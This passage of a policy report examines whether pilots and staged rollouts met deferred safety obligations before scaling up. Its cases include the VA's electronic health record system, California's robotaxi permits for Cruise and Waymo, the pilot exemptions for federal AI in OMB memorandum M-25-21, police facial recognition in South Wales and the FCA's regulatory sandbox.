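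The detection obligation therefore counts as met late. The equipment came about eight years after the first of these roads opened, and equipment that met the national standard came after about nine. A government review in 2020 concluded that in most ways the roads were as safe as conventional motorways or safer, because collisions between moving vehicles were less common. The delay still mattered, because the risk of hitting a stationary vehicle was higher, and refuges and radar are meant to reduce that risk.

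### The veterans' health record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than nine million veterans. In October 2020 its hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first to use a new electronic record system from Cerner, a company that Oracle bought in 2022. The VA planned to extend the system to about 170 more sites.

Four days after the switch, someone at the hospital reported lost orders. When the software could not match a doctor's order for a scan or an appointment to a destination, it put the order in a holding area called the "unknown queue" without warning the doctor. The staff did not know the queue existed. More than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). VA's reviewers linked them to 149 cases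 of harm and classed two as major and 52 as moderate. One of the lost orders was for follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, who later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand.

The queue was one of 60 safety concerns that a VA patient safety team identified in Spokane in May 2021. The department paused new deployments that year to review the programme. In late 2021, health officials told senior leaders that the queue had harmed patients. The leaders still deployed the system at four more sites between March and June 2022. In April 2022, the head of the programme office told Congress that there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patient.

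At VA's request, Cerner removed the unmatched destinations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. The department's deputy secretary maintained that such measures had been very effective and that most unfulfilled orders were due to human error. The inspector general disagreed. On 23 June 2022 the head of the programme office said that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but inspectors had found 522 orders in it that morning.

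Case (2024) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that when the system reached Columbus, Ohio, other problems the safety team had identified a year earlier were still a factor in many of the hospital's pharmacy safety reports. The pharmacy had to hire nine more clinical pharmacists, an increase of 62%, and wrote about 29 workarounds. VA counted 1,134 patient safety events related to the system between the first launch and 8 May 2022, according to TechNation.

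Some of the harm reached hospitals that weren't using the new software. A pilot is meant to limit how many people a fault can reach, but a shared database had removed much of that limit. Since October 2020, a coding error had been sending out wrong identification numbers for medicines, which VA's older system used to check for allergies and dangerous combinations. Staff at a hospital on the old system noticed only in March 2023. Cerner's successor corrected new prescriptions within a week but did not correct the old data. Case also described other transmission faults, and a patient who went without a vital steroid because the old system did not show the latest prescription. By September 2023, about 250,000 veterans were potentially at risk if they sought care at a hospital on the old system.

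VA halted the rollout in April 2023. By then, the first five sites had had 360 outages and other major incidents, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). Over the next three years, VA deployed the system at only one more site, which it shared with the military, in March 2024.

Many audit recommendations were still open as VA prepared to restart its electronic health record (EHR) rollout. The inspector general had made 70 recommendations by February 2024, of which 18 had been open for more than two years. In January 2026, with the restart planned for April, 32 were not fully implemented. GAO, the congressional auditor, had made 18 separate recommendations. VA had fully implemented two of those by December 2025, according to *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled* in Becker's Hospital Review. It had implemented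 four by August 2026 and seven by November.

These totals include items that are not safety defects, such as the cost estimate and better schedule on GAO's list. A falling total can also mislead, because auditors sometimes close a recommendation that nobody has carried out. Baumgartner (2026), the congressman whose district includes Spokane, asked VA in August how it planned to address the recommendations that the inspector general had closed as "not implemented".

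Five of GAO's 18 recommendations set conditions for further deployment. VA met two of them, which covered faults found in system tests. The other three asked VA to improve staff readiness, show progress towards user satisfaction targets, and make sure that data moved from the old system was good enough. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) reported that in August, with deployments under way again, VA had partly implemented the recommendation on satisfaction but not those on readiness and data. GAO lacked evidence that VA had done the data work, which doesn't establish that the work wasn't done. GAO can only advise, and VA resumed deployment without showing that it had met these three conditions.

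How to judge this programme depends on when scale-up began. If it began with the four extra sites in 2022, VA expanded with known hazards unresolved and fixed some of them late. But five sites out of 170 are arguably still a pilot. On that view, the 2023 halt came in time, VA made some repairs before scale-up, and the current expansion is the real test. Either way, the programme as a whole is classed as "unresolved" because some recommendations remain open.

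VA brought its electronic health record system to 13 sites in 2026 and plans to add 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's November testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA officials say the four Michigan hospitals that went first in this expansion are generally meeting their performance targets, though a survey of users isn't finished. A former Oracle employee has made an unproven allegation that the company laid them off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio (2026), *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*).

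### Rental e-scooters

Britain's e-scooter trials also went wrong, but less visibly. In July 2020 the government allowed selected towns and cities to host rental schemes so that it could learn enough to decide on permanent rules. It expected the trials to run for 12 months. In the meantime, temporary rules limited speed to 15.5 miles an hour and required insurance through the operator and a driving licence for every rider.

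The government published a national evaluation of the trials in December 2022 but did not produce the rules. A transport bill promised in May 2022 would have created a new legal category for such vehicles, but ministers never introduced it. The trials were meant to last a year, but ministers kept extending them, first into 2022, then to 2024 and 2026. An extension announced in 2025 runs to May 2028, when the trials will have lasted nearly eight years.

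The outcome is "never scaled", which is fairly reassuring for the rental schemes because their riders have had the temporary protections throughout. Meanwhile, people bought hundreds of thousands of their own e-scooters, which remain illegal on public roads and needn't have a speed limiter or insurance. Extending a trial can't stop the technology from spreading outside it. The extensions also suited ministers, because each one kept the schemes open without requiring a decision on the difficult part.

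### Did anyone fix the defects first?

The clearest success in these records is at VA. In February 2021, GAO recommended that the department postpone deployment at new sites until it had closed every critical finding from its system tests and had closed or formally deferred every high-severity one. VA agreed. Harris reports that later sites had no critical or high-severity test findings, and GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented.

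Those later sites appear to include the four from 2022, where patients met hazards that VA already knew about. VA had still satisfied the condition it was given, because the advice covered faults found in testing before launch. It did not cover the problems that were hurting people, such as the unknown queue, which staff discovered when they used the system on real patients.

The Defense Department bought the same software and checked it more broadly. It began using the software at four facilities in Washington state in 2017. In 2018, its independent operational testers, who watch staff use a system in real working conditions, concluded that the software was neither effective nor suitable. The department worked on the problems until September 2019 before moving to the next group of hospitals. GAO found in 2021 that the department had improved the system's performance and dealt with issues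 from the first sites, although some specialist clinics were still struggling. The department completed the rollout in March 2024.

That makes it only a partial success, but it followed the right order, with an outside test, then a pause, then repairs before expansion to more hospitals. GAO has asked VA since 2023 to commission the same kind of independent assessment, but as of August 2026, VA had no plans to do so.

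## Do staged permits for driverless cars hold back expansion until problems are settled?

The Defense Department chose to pause and fix its software before sending it to more hospitals. California law tries to impose a similar order on driverless car companies by requiring a new permit at each stage of growth. Companies do have to expand in stages, but they can reach the next stage with known problems unsolved.

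### What a company must show at each stage

Two California agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. The DMV requirements below come from its April announcement of new rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

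| Stage | What the DMV requires | What the CPUC allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A testing permit | Free rides, or paid rides with a further permit |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver | Free rides, with a passenger safety plan |
| Commercial service | 50,000 miles of driverless testing and a "safety case" | Paid rides, once the CPUC approves the plan |

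A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car's hardware, software and operations are safe. Most of the assurance that the car is safe has to come from this argument, because the mileage proves little. If a car drives 50,000 miles without crashing, we can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles, which is slightly more than many Americans drive in a year.

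The passenger safety plan covers things such as how riders find the right car, how they reach the company during a trip, and what staff do if someone threatens a rider. The CPUC checks that the plan is complete and reasonable. It doesn't require any particular safety record, because in 2020 it decided to collect data first and consider performance targets once the industry was more mature. A company can therefore start charging for rides before anyone has decided how often its cars may stall in traffic or obstruct a fire engine.

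### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022, covering part of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am. There was then too little data to weigh the cars' risks against their benefits, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137*.

In December 2022 Cruise asked to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, and city agencies objected. Between late May and the end of that year, people had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and driven over a fire hose. By 7 August 2023 the city had evidence of more than 50 occasions when driverless cars had impeded first responders. In the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023),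 officials complained that they didn't know the total number of unexpected stops because the operators did not disclose it.

The city wanted the commission to create measures of readiness and give the public at least 30 days to review the results before any expansion. It also wanted paid driverless cars kept out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours. The commission approved the expansion on 10 August without any of these limits.

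The CPUC gave its reasons in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). It agreed that the incidents were hazardous, but pointed out that the DMV was responsible for how the cars drove and that the CPUC's own rules set no performance threshold. It called the city's reports anecdotes and left better data collection to a later rulemaking. When the city asked for an environmental review first, the commission answered that it needed "the data this step will generate". In the CPUC's press release on the vote, Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

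The commission had good grounds for doubting the city's statistics. The city had estimated Cruise's rate of injury crashes from four collisions in about 790,000 miles of driving. A safety driver was in the car in three of the four, and another road user had hit the Cruise car from behind in three. But the companies held the data that would have allowed a better analysis. The 50,000 miles that California now requires are also too few to show that a car is safe, if 790,000 are too few to show that it is dangerous.

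A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was answering a call, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied hiding the dragging from the DMV but later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its paid driverless service never resumed, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The CPUC still lists the August approval as stayed, meaning on hold.

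The city had complained about cars that blocked streets and emergency crews, but the DMV suspended Cruise over what a car did after hitting someone and what the company said about it. Fixing the blockages would probably not have prevented the events that led to the suspension. Even a refusal in August might not have kept the car off the street where it hit someone, because Cruise already had permission to give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour.

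Regulators were responsible for most of the deferred work, and they finished it late. The CPUC adopted its new reporting rules in November 2024 (Baker 2026, *Track 1A Decision*), 15 months after the vote and about a year after Cruise's cars had left the road. California's new rules on emergency scenes followed in April 2026. Cruise's interference with first responders counts as "unresolved" because the service ended before anyone had shown that the problem was fixed.

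### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, won permission for paid driverless rides in San Francisco on the same day as Cruise's expansion. San Francisco challenged the permit in court and lost. The CPUC let Waymo into parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, before the new reporting rules existed, and into San José in May 2025. In August 2026, the CPUC approved a much larger expansion, which brought the total to 18 counties (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). Waymo is aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

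San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Huneycutt ruled that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the protest was out of scope. But CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during such disruptions, and Waymo described its procedures before the approval.

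Splitting approval between the DMV and the CPUC left another gap. The DMV approved the larger territory in November 2025, nine months before the CPUC did in August 2026. In May, between the two approvals, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The DMV responded separately with restrictions and corrective measures, but the expansion didn't have to wait until those had been shown to work.

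Waymo's crash record is the best argument for letting it grow. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an R Street Institute op-ed that favours the expansion, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, which counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This makes the comparison fairer, because human drivers often don't report minor crashes.

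Waymo's own figures are more flattering. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These figures cover only trips with no human at the wheel, and they depend on how well the human benchmark matches where and when Waymo drives. Serious crashes are also rare, so the 95% figure is less precise than it looks.

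Waymo's cars probably crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they have mostly driven. But a crash rate doesn't count incidents such as blocking a fire engine, and an average over all roads is weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo offered rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas. The problems behind its recent recalls mostly did not involve collisions, so they would barely affect its crash rate.

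### Recalls that didn't end the problem

When a company finds a safety defect, US law requires it to notify the regulator, NHTSA, and fix the defect through a recall. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually a software update, and the cars can often keep operating in the meantime. A recall is therefore more like a deadline for fixing the defect than a condition the company must meet before expanding.

In late 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses with flashing lights. The formal recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo said every car had the fix by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The fix didn't end the violations,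 though it may have lowered their rate, since the fleet was growing.

The freeway problem followed a similar course. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and in June filed a recall that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere else.

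Waymo filed two more recalls that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo was still developing the fix for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The school bus and construction zone obligations both count as "unresolved" because Waymo nominally delivered a repair for each but kept expanding while the behaviour continued.

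### Tesla

Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a human in the driver's seat and runs on the same kind of charter permit as a limousine company. A CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla was not operating an autonomous vehicle service there. According to Electrek, the permit doesn't require the safety reports that Waymo and Zoox must file.

Tesla built up its driverless service in Texas, which has no comparable sequence of permits. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. In January 2026 Tesla started removing these monitors from a few cars at a time. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August. Tesla's count of miles driven without a monitor rose from 380,000 in late July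 to more than a million by 3 September, by which time the service had also expanded beyond Austin (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That month Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

Removing the monitors gradually was sensible because a fault would at first have affected only a few unsupervised cars. But Tesla does not appear to have published a standard that the cars had to meet before it removed the monitors. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company met its safety conditions before scale-up or simply decided it was ready.

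### Is a quick suspension enough?

California's new rules address several complaints San Francisco made in 2023. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV now collects data on cars that get stuck, and it can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without suspending the whole permit. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Some other provisions take effect in stages.

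The DMV can stop a service much faster than regulators acted in any case in the medicines data. It suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and barred Waymo from freeways six days after the incursion on Route 101, whereas the FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin's breast cancer approval. A DMV suspension also automatically halts the company's paid passenger service.

A fast suspension limits how many people a fault can hurt, but only after someone has been exposed to it. It helps most when minor failures come before serious ones and the regulator hears about them. Waymo's freeway incursions fit that description, since the company reported no collisions or injuries from them. Cruise's crash does not, because a woman was seriously injured before the DMV could act, and the agency then had to rely partly on the company's account of what had happened.

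A suspension also does little good if the company can return before it has solved the problem. After its first freeway pause, Waymo issued a software fix and returned to service, but more incursions followed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that this time the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV has in effect made a fix a condition of freeway service, but only after a missed deadline and months of freeway driving.

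A stricter requirement for expanding onto freeways would have been better from the start. Los Angeles's transport department had asked the CPUC to require a new statement of 30 days' road experience when a company adds a type of road, such as freeways. In September 2026 Baker, a CPUC commissioner, proposed rejecting this because established companies already had experience on the road. But Waymo had years of experience on city streets, and its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes. Thirty days might well have been too short to expose the trouble with construction zones, however.

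## Do government AI pilots meet the rules they were excused from?

A US federal agency that pilots AI approves the pilot, runs it, and decides when to expand it, whereas California's regulators are separate from the car companies they oversee. The rules for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management and is part of the Executive Office of the President. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, excuses pilots from safety requirements in unusually plain terms, so it should be a good test of whether agencies meet those requirements later. The public record is so far too thin to tell. British police trials of facial recognition are better documented, mainly because of a lawsuit.

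### What a pilot may skip

The memorandum's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency that uses such a system must follow seven minimum practices. It has to test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency also has to monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, let people appeal decisions that harm them, and invite feedback from users and the public.

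A pilot is exempt from these practices on four conditions:

- It is "of limited scale and duration". The memorandum sets no maximum for either.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices anyway "where practicable".

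Only the certification is a plain yes-or-no matter. Agencies have a lot of room to interpret the other three.

The exemption has no expiry date, but it covers only pilots. An agency must complete the impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, so on paper a pilot cannot move to wider use without it. For systems already in use, agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices, and they had to stop using any system that did not comply.

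Separately, a chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary with its reasons, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. None of these requirements applies to a pilot, so an agency that doesn't want to publish its reasons has some incentive to call a small deployment a pilot.

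There is a reasonable case for the exemption. In interviews for Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), technologists who had successfully expanded pilots stressed how much it helped when a supervisor explicitly let them experiment. Some of the information an impact assessment needs, such as how staff react to the AI's output, is also hard to get without a trial. But someone who wrongly loses a benefit during a trial is harmed just as much when the trial is small.

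### The rules before 2025

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum that had no general exemption for pilots. OMB then excused agencies only while they were evaluating a product they might buy, or testing a system under controlled conditions to comply with the rules. It encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, but "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards in place". Agencies were supposed to have protections ready when a pilot began, but can now add most of them afterwards.

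*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies the pilot exemption as new. It also describes the waiver test as more permissive than before, but the two memoranda word that test identically. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) emphasizes how much stayed the same, including the rule that an agency must comply or stop using the system.

Agencies first had to comply with that rule by 1 December 2024, but could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year. By 16 December they had identified 227 uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and 206 of these (91%) had extensions, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing emerging risks, and for impact assessments. Brookings later counted 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory,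 so the share with extensions would be 59% if OMB granted no more.

The longest extensions would have ended in December 2025. By then M-25-21 had rewritten the requirements and moved the deadline to April 2026, 16 months after the original date, so the original obligations count as "changed" for most of these systems.

### What agencies reported

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt the 2025 figures from OMB's combined file. The 41 reporting agencies listed 3,611 uses, of which 445 were high-impact and 440 were pilots. AI Analytics does not say how many were both, which is the number that matters here. If pilots were as common among high-impact uses as among all uses, there would be about 54 high-impact pilots, but the actual share may differ.

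Agencies also answered questions about safeguards for some of the high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | In place, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 35% |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 29% |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 29% |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 31% |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 35% |
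| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 29% |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 13% |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 37% |

For each safeguard, about 71% of the 445 uses have no answer. AI Analytics treats this as the main finding, but agencies did not have to answer for many of them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required the information only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, so the blanks include pilots and systems still in development. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for instance, accounts for 215 of the 445 uses but had only 90 deployed in April 2026.

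Brookings avoided this problem by looking only at deployed high-impact uses, and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. That figure must predate VA's April update, when the department filled in every safeguard field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Those 90 are 20% of all high-impact uses in the inventory, and therefore at least 20% of the deployed ones, so at most 80% could have been incomplete after the update.

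The answers agencies gave are more worrying than the ones they left blank. Of the 127 uses with an answer about pre-deployment testing, 82 were still being tested. Only deployed uses had to answer, so agencies probably deployed most of those 82 before finishing the tests.

### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes compliance at 28 agencies shortly after 3 April 2026. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. VA said it had complied. It had also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which meets the rule if staff did stop using them.

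Compliance was incomplete or unclear at other agencies. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring procedures as still in development. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not posted updates. These two departments account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, including an app that immigration and other officers use to identify people from photographs of their faces. DHS had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay, but agencies had known about most of the required practices since March 2024.

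An agency can also escape the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Energy Department did so in April for two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That seems defensible, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide questions about people's rights. Other cases look more doubtful. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, agencies justified the change by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

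Agencies ruled that a further 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fall into categories that OMB presumes to be. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler, who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, warns that the "principal basis" test may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision, so an agency can often argue that the person's judgement was the main basis. Friedler suggests that a test of whether the AI plays any part in the decision would be easier to apply, though it would also cover many more systems.

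Formal waivers, by contrast, have been rare. The clearest example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool that it did not even classify as high-impact. The small number of waivers does not necessarily mean that agencies are complying, because reclassifying a system or calling it a pilot can also excuse it from the rules.

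### Why nobody can follow a pilot

FedScoop's reporting follows one high-impact pilot across two versions of the State Department's inventory, which listed it as a pilot early in 2026 and as retired in April. Going by the inventory, the pilot was never scaled up, although a spokesperson said that the department had decommissioned none of its AI uses.

No published analysis appears to trace a high-impact pilot into full deployment and check its safeguards. Tracing pilots is difficult partly because some agencies don't maintain the permanent ID that every use should have, and OMB lets agencies delete the ID column from their public inventories. Matching by name, as Brookings did, could still identify some pilots that later became deployed systems, but it would miss any that an agency had renamed.

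A harder problem is that the inventory doesn't record when an agency completed each safeguard. Its only date field holds the start date for a pilot and the date of operation for a deployed system. An agency that tested a system a year before deployment and one that tested it a year after would both answer that testing had taken place. If VA's 90 completed entries are accurate, the safeguards now exist, but readers can't tell which ones VA had in place when it deployed each system. The inventory also has no field for when a pilot should end or whether the chief AI officer certified it.

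Adding a completion date to each safeguard answer would fix most of this and take little extra effort, because agencies must already document the work. Agencies would also need to report which safeguards they applied during a pilot, because they currently don't have to publish answers about its safeguards until they call it deployed.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software scores how similar two faces are and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces mistaken alerts but misses more people on the list. A police officer reviews each alert before colleagues approach anyone.

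South Wales Police led the national trials of facial recognition. It used the technology about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). One deployment, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who says the cameras filmed him that day and again at a defence exhibition, sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty.

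The courts considered whether the force had met duties that already applied to it, since no memorandum had excused this trial from any of them. These included the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court ruled for the police in 2019. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2020 and declared that the force had breached the equality duty both before and during its use of the technology.

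According to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), there was evidence that facial recognition in general misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often. The court held that the police force had not done all it reasonably could to meet its duty, because it had failed to check whether its own software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased.

In the slides *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, says the force started with little evidence about bias and had no access to the manufacturer's information. The Post Office made a similar complaint about Horizon's supplier. Goulding reads the judgment to mean that a public body can't rely on its own lack of evidence, because the purpose of the duty is to make it look for evidence. Liberty was on the winning side, but this reading fits the court's declaration, which expressly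 covers the period before use. A police force therefore can't use a trial as a reason to put off asking whether its software is biased. M-25-21 would let a US agency postpone formal testing of a similar system until after a pilot, though the agency would still have to obey civil rights law.

The court also found that the trial lacked an adequate legal basis for interfering with people's privacy, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Some watchlists included people only of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The inadequate legal basis also made the force's data protection assessment deficient.

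The ruling came more than three years after the first deployment. But both sides had agreed to seek early guidance while the technology was still on trial and before any national rollout, so it came in time to affect expansion. Its practical effect was limited because the parties agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, and the court did not order the police to stop.

### What the police did next

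A bias test followed in 2023, when the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published results for the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. At the threshold the forces used, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups or between men and women. At lower thresholds, the software falsely matched Black people more often. The findings support the forces' choice of threshold but don't cover other software.

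The check in the South Wales trial came about six years after the cameras first went up, so that obligation was met late. It is unclear when the trial ended, and therefore whether the check came before scale-up, because the Metropolitan Police had already begun operational use in 2020. But much of the later growth came after the check.

That growth has been large. In a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, the Metropolitan Police temporarily mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed them, nearly as many as the number of faces South Wales Police may have scanned in its first 50 deployments. The pilot led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, and the force planned to bring the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Arrests are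 a fair measure of how useful the cameras are, but they don't measure whether mistaken alerts fall more heavily on some groups, which the equality duty requires the police to consider.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the force to wait for Parliament to legislate, citing a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The Bridges judgment required clearer rules on watchlists and locations, but police policies could supply those without a new Act.

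The government now intends to legislate anyway. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. The Police Reform Bill would establish the framework for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police biometrics supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. The framework counts as "unresolved" for now because the police are expanding their use of the cameras before Parliament has passed it.

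## What do regulatory sandboxes show about firms that leave them?

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or adapted. A company in a sandbox has to satisfy an outside regulator, whereas a US federal agency can approve its own AI pilot. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first sandbox to applicants in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

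Sandbox exits should be a good test of whether firms meet deferred obligations, because the regulator knows what it excused each firm from and often decides whether the firm may grow. But regulators have published much more about the firms that enter sandboxes than about the terms on which firms leave.

### From application to exit

A firm that applies to the FCA's sandbox has to show that its product is genuinely innovative, would benefit consumers, needs the sandbox's help and is ready to test. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first check takes two to three weeks and a panel's decision another 8 to 12 weeks. Firms generally need authorisation to offer regulated financial services in Britain, and most start-ups don't have it. A start-up that gets into the sandbox therefore applies for a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. The test usually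 lasts about six months, and the firm then has three months to send the FCA a final report. To carry on without the restrictions, it has to apply to have them removed.

The firm and the FCA agree on customer safeguards before the test starts. Every firm needs a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One company promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or else lend them 95% of the value, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans.

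In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations. One firm sent customers the software's report straight away but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A firm can afford to check every recommendation in a small test, but checking them for every customer would cancel much of the saving from automation, so the firm will want to stop as it grows. The FCA's report doesn't say how reliable the software had to be before a firm could stop checking.

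### Why restricted authorisation is a gate

The limits on a restricted authorisation, such as a maximum number of customers, are legally binding. If the test goes badly, or the firm never does the remaining work, the limits stay in place until the FCA agrees to lift them. Accelerated approval for medicines has the opposite default, since a company can keep selling the drug until somebody acts to stop it.

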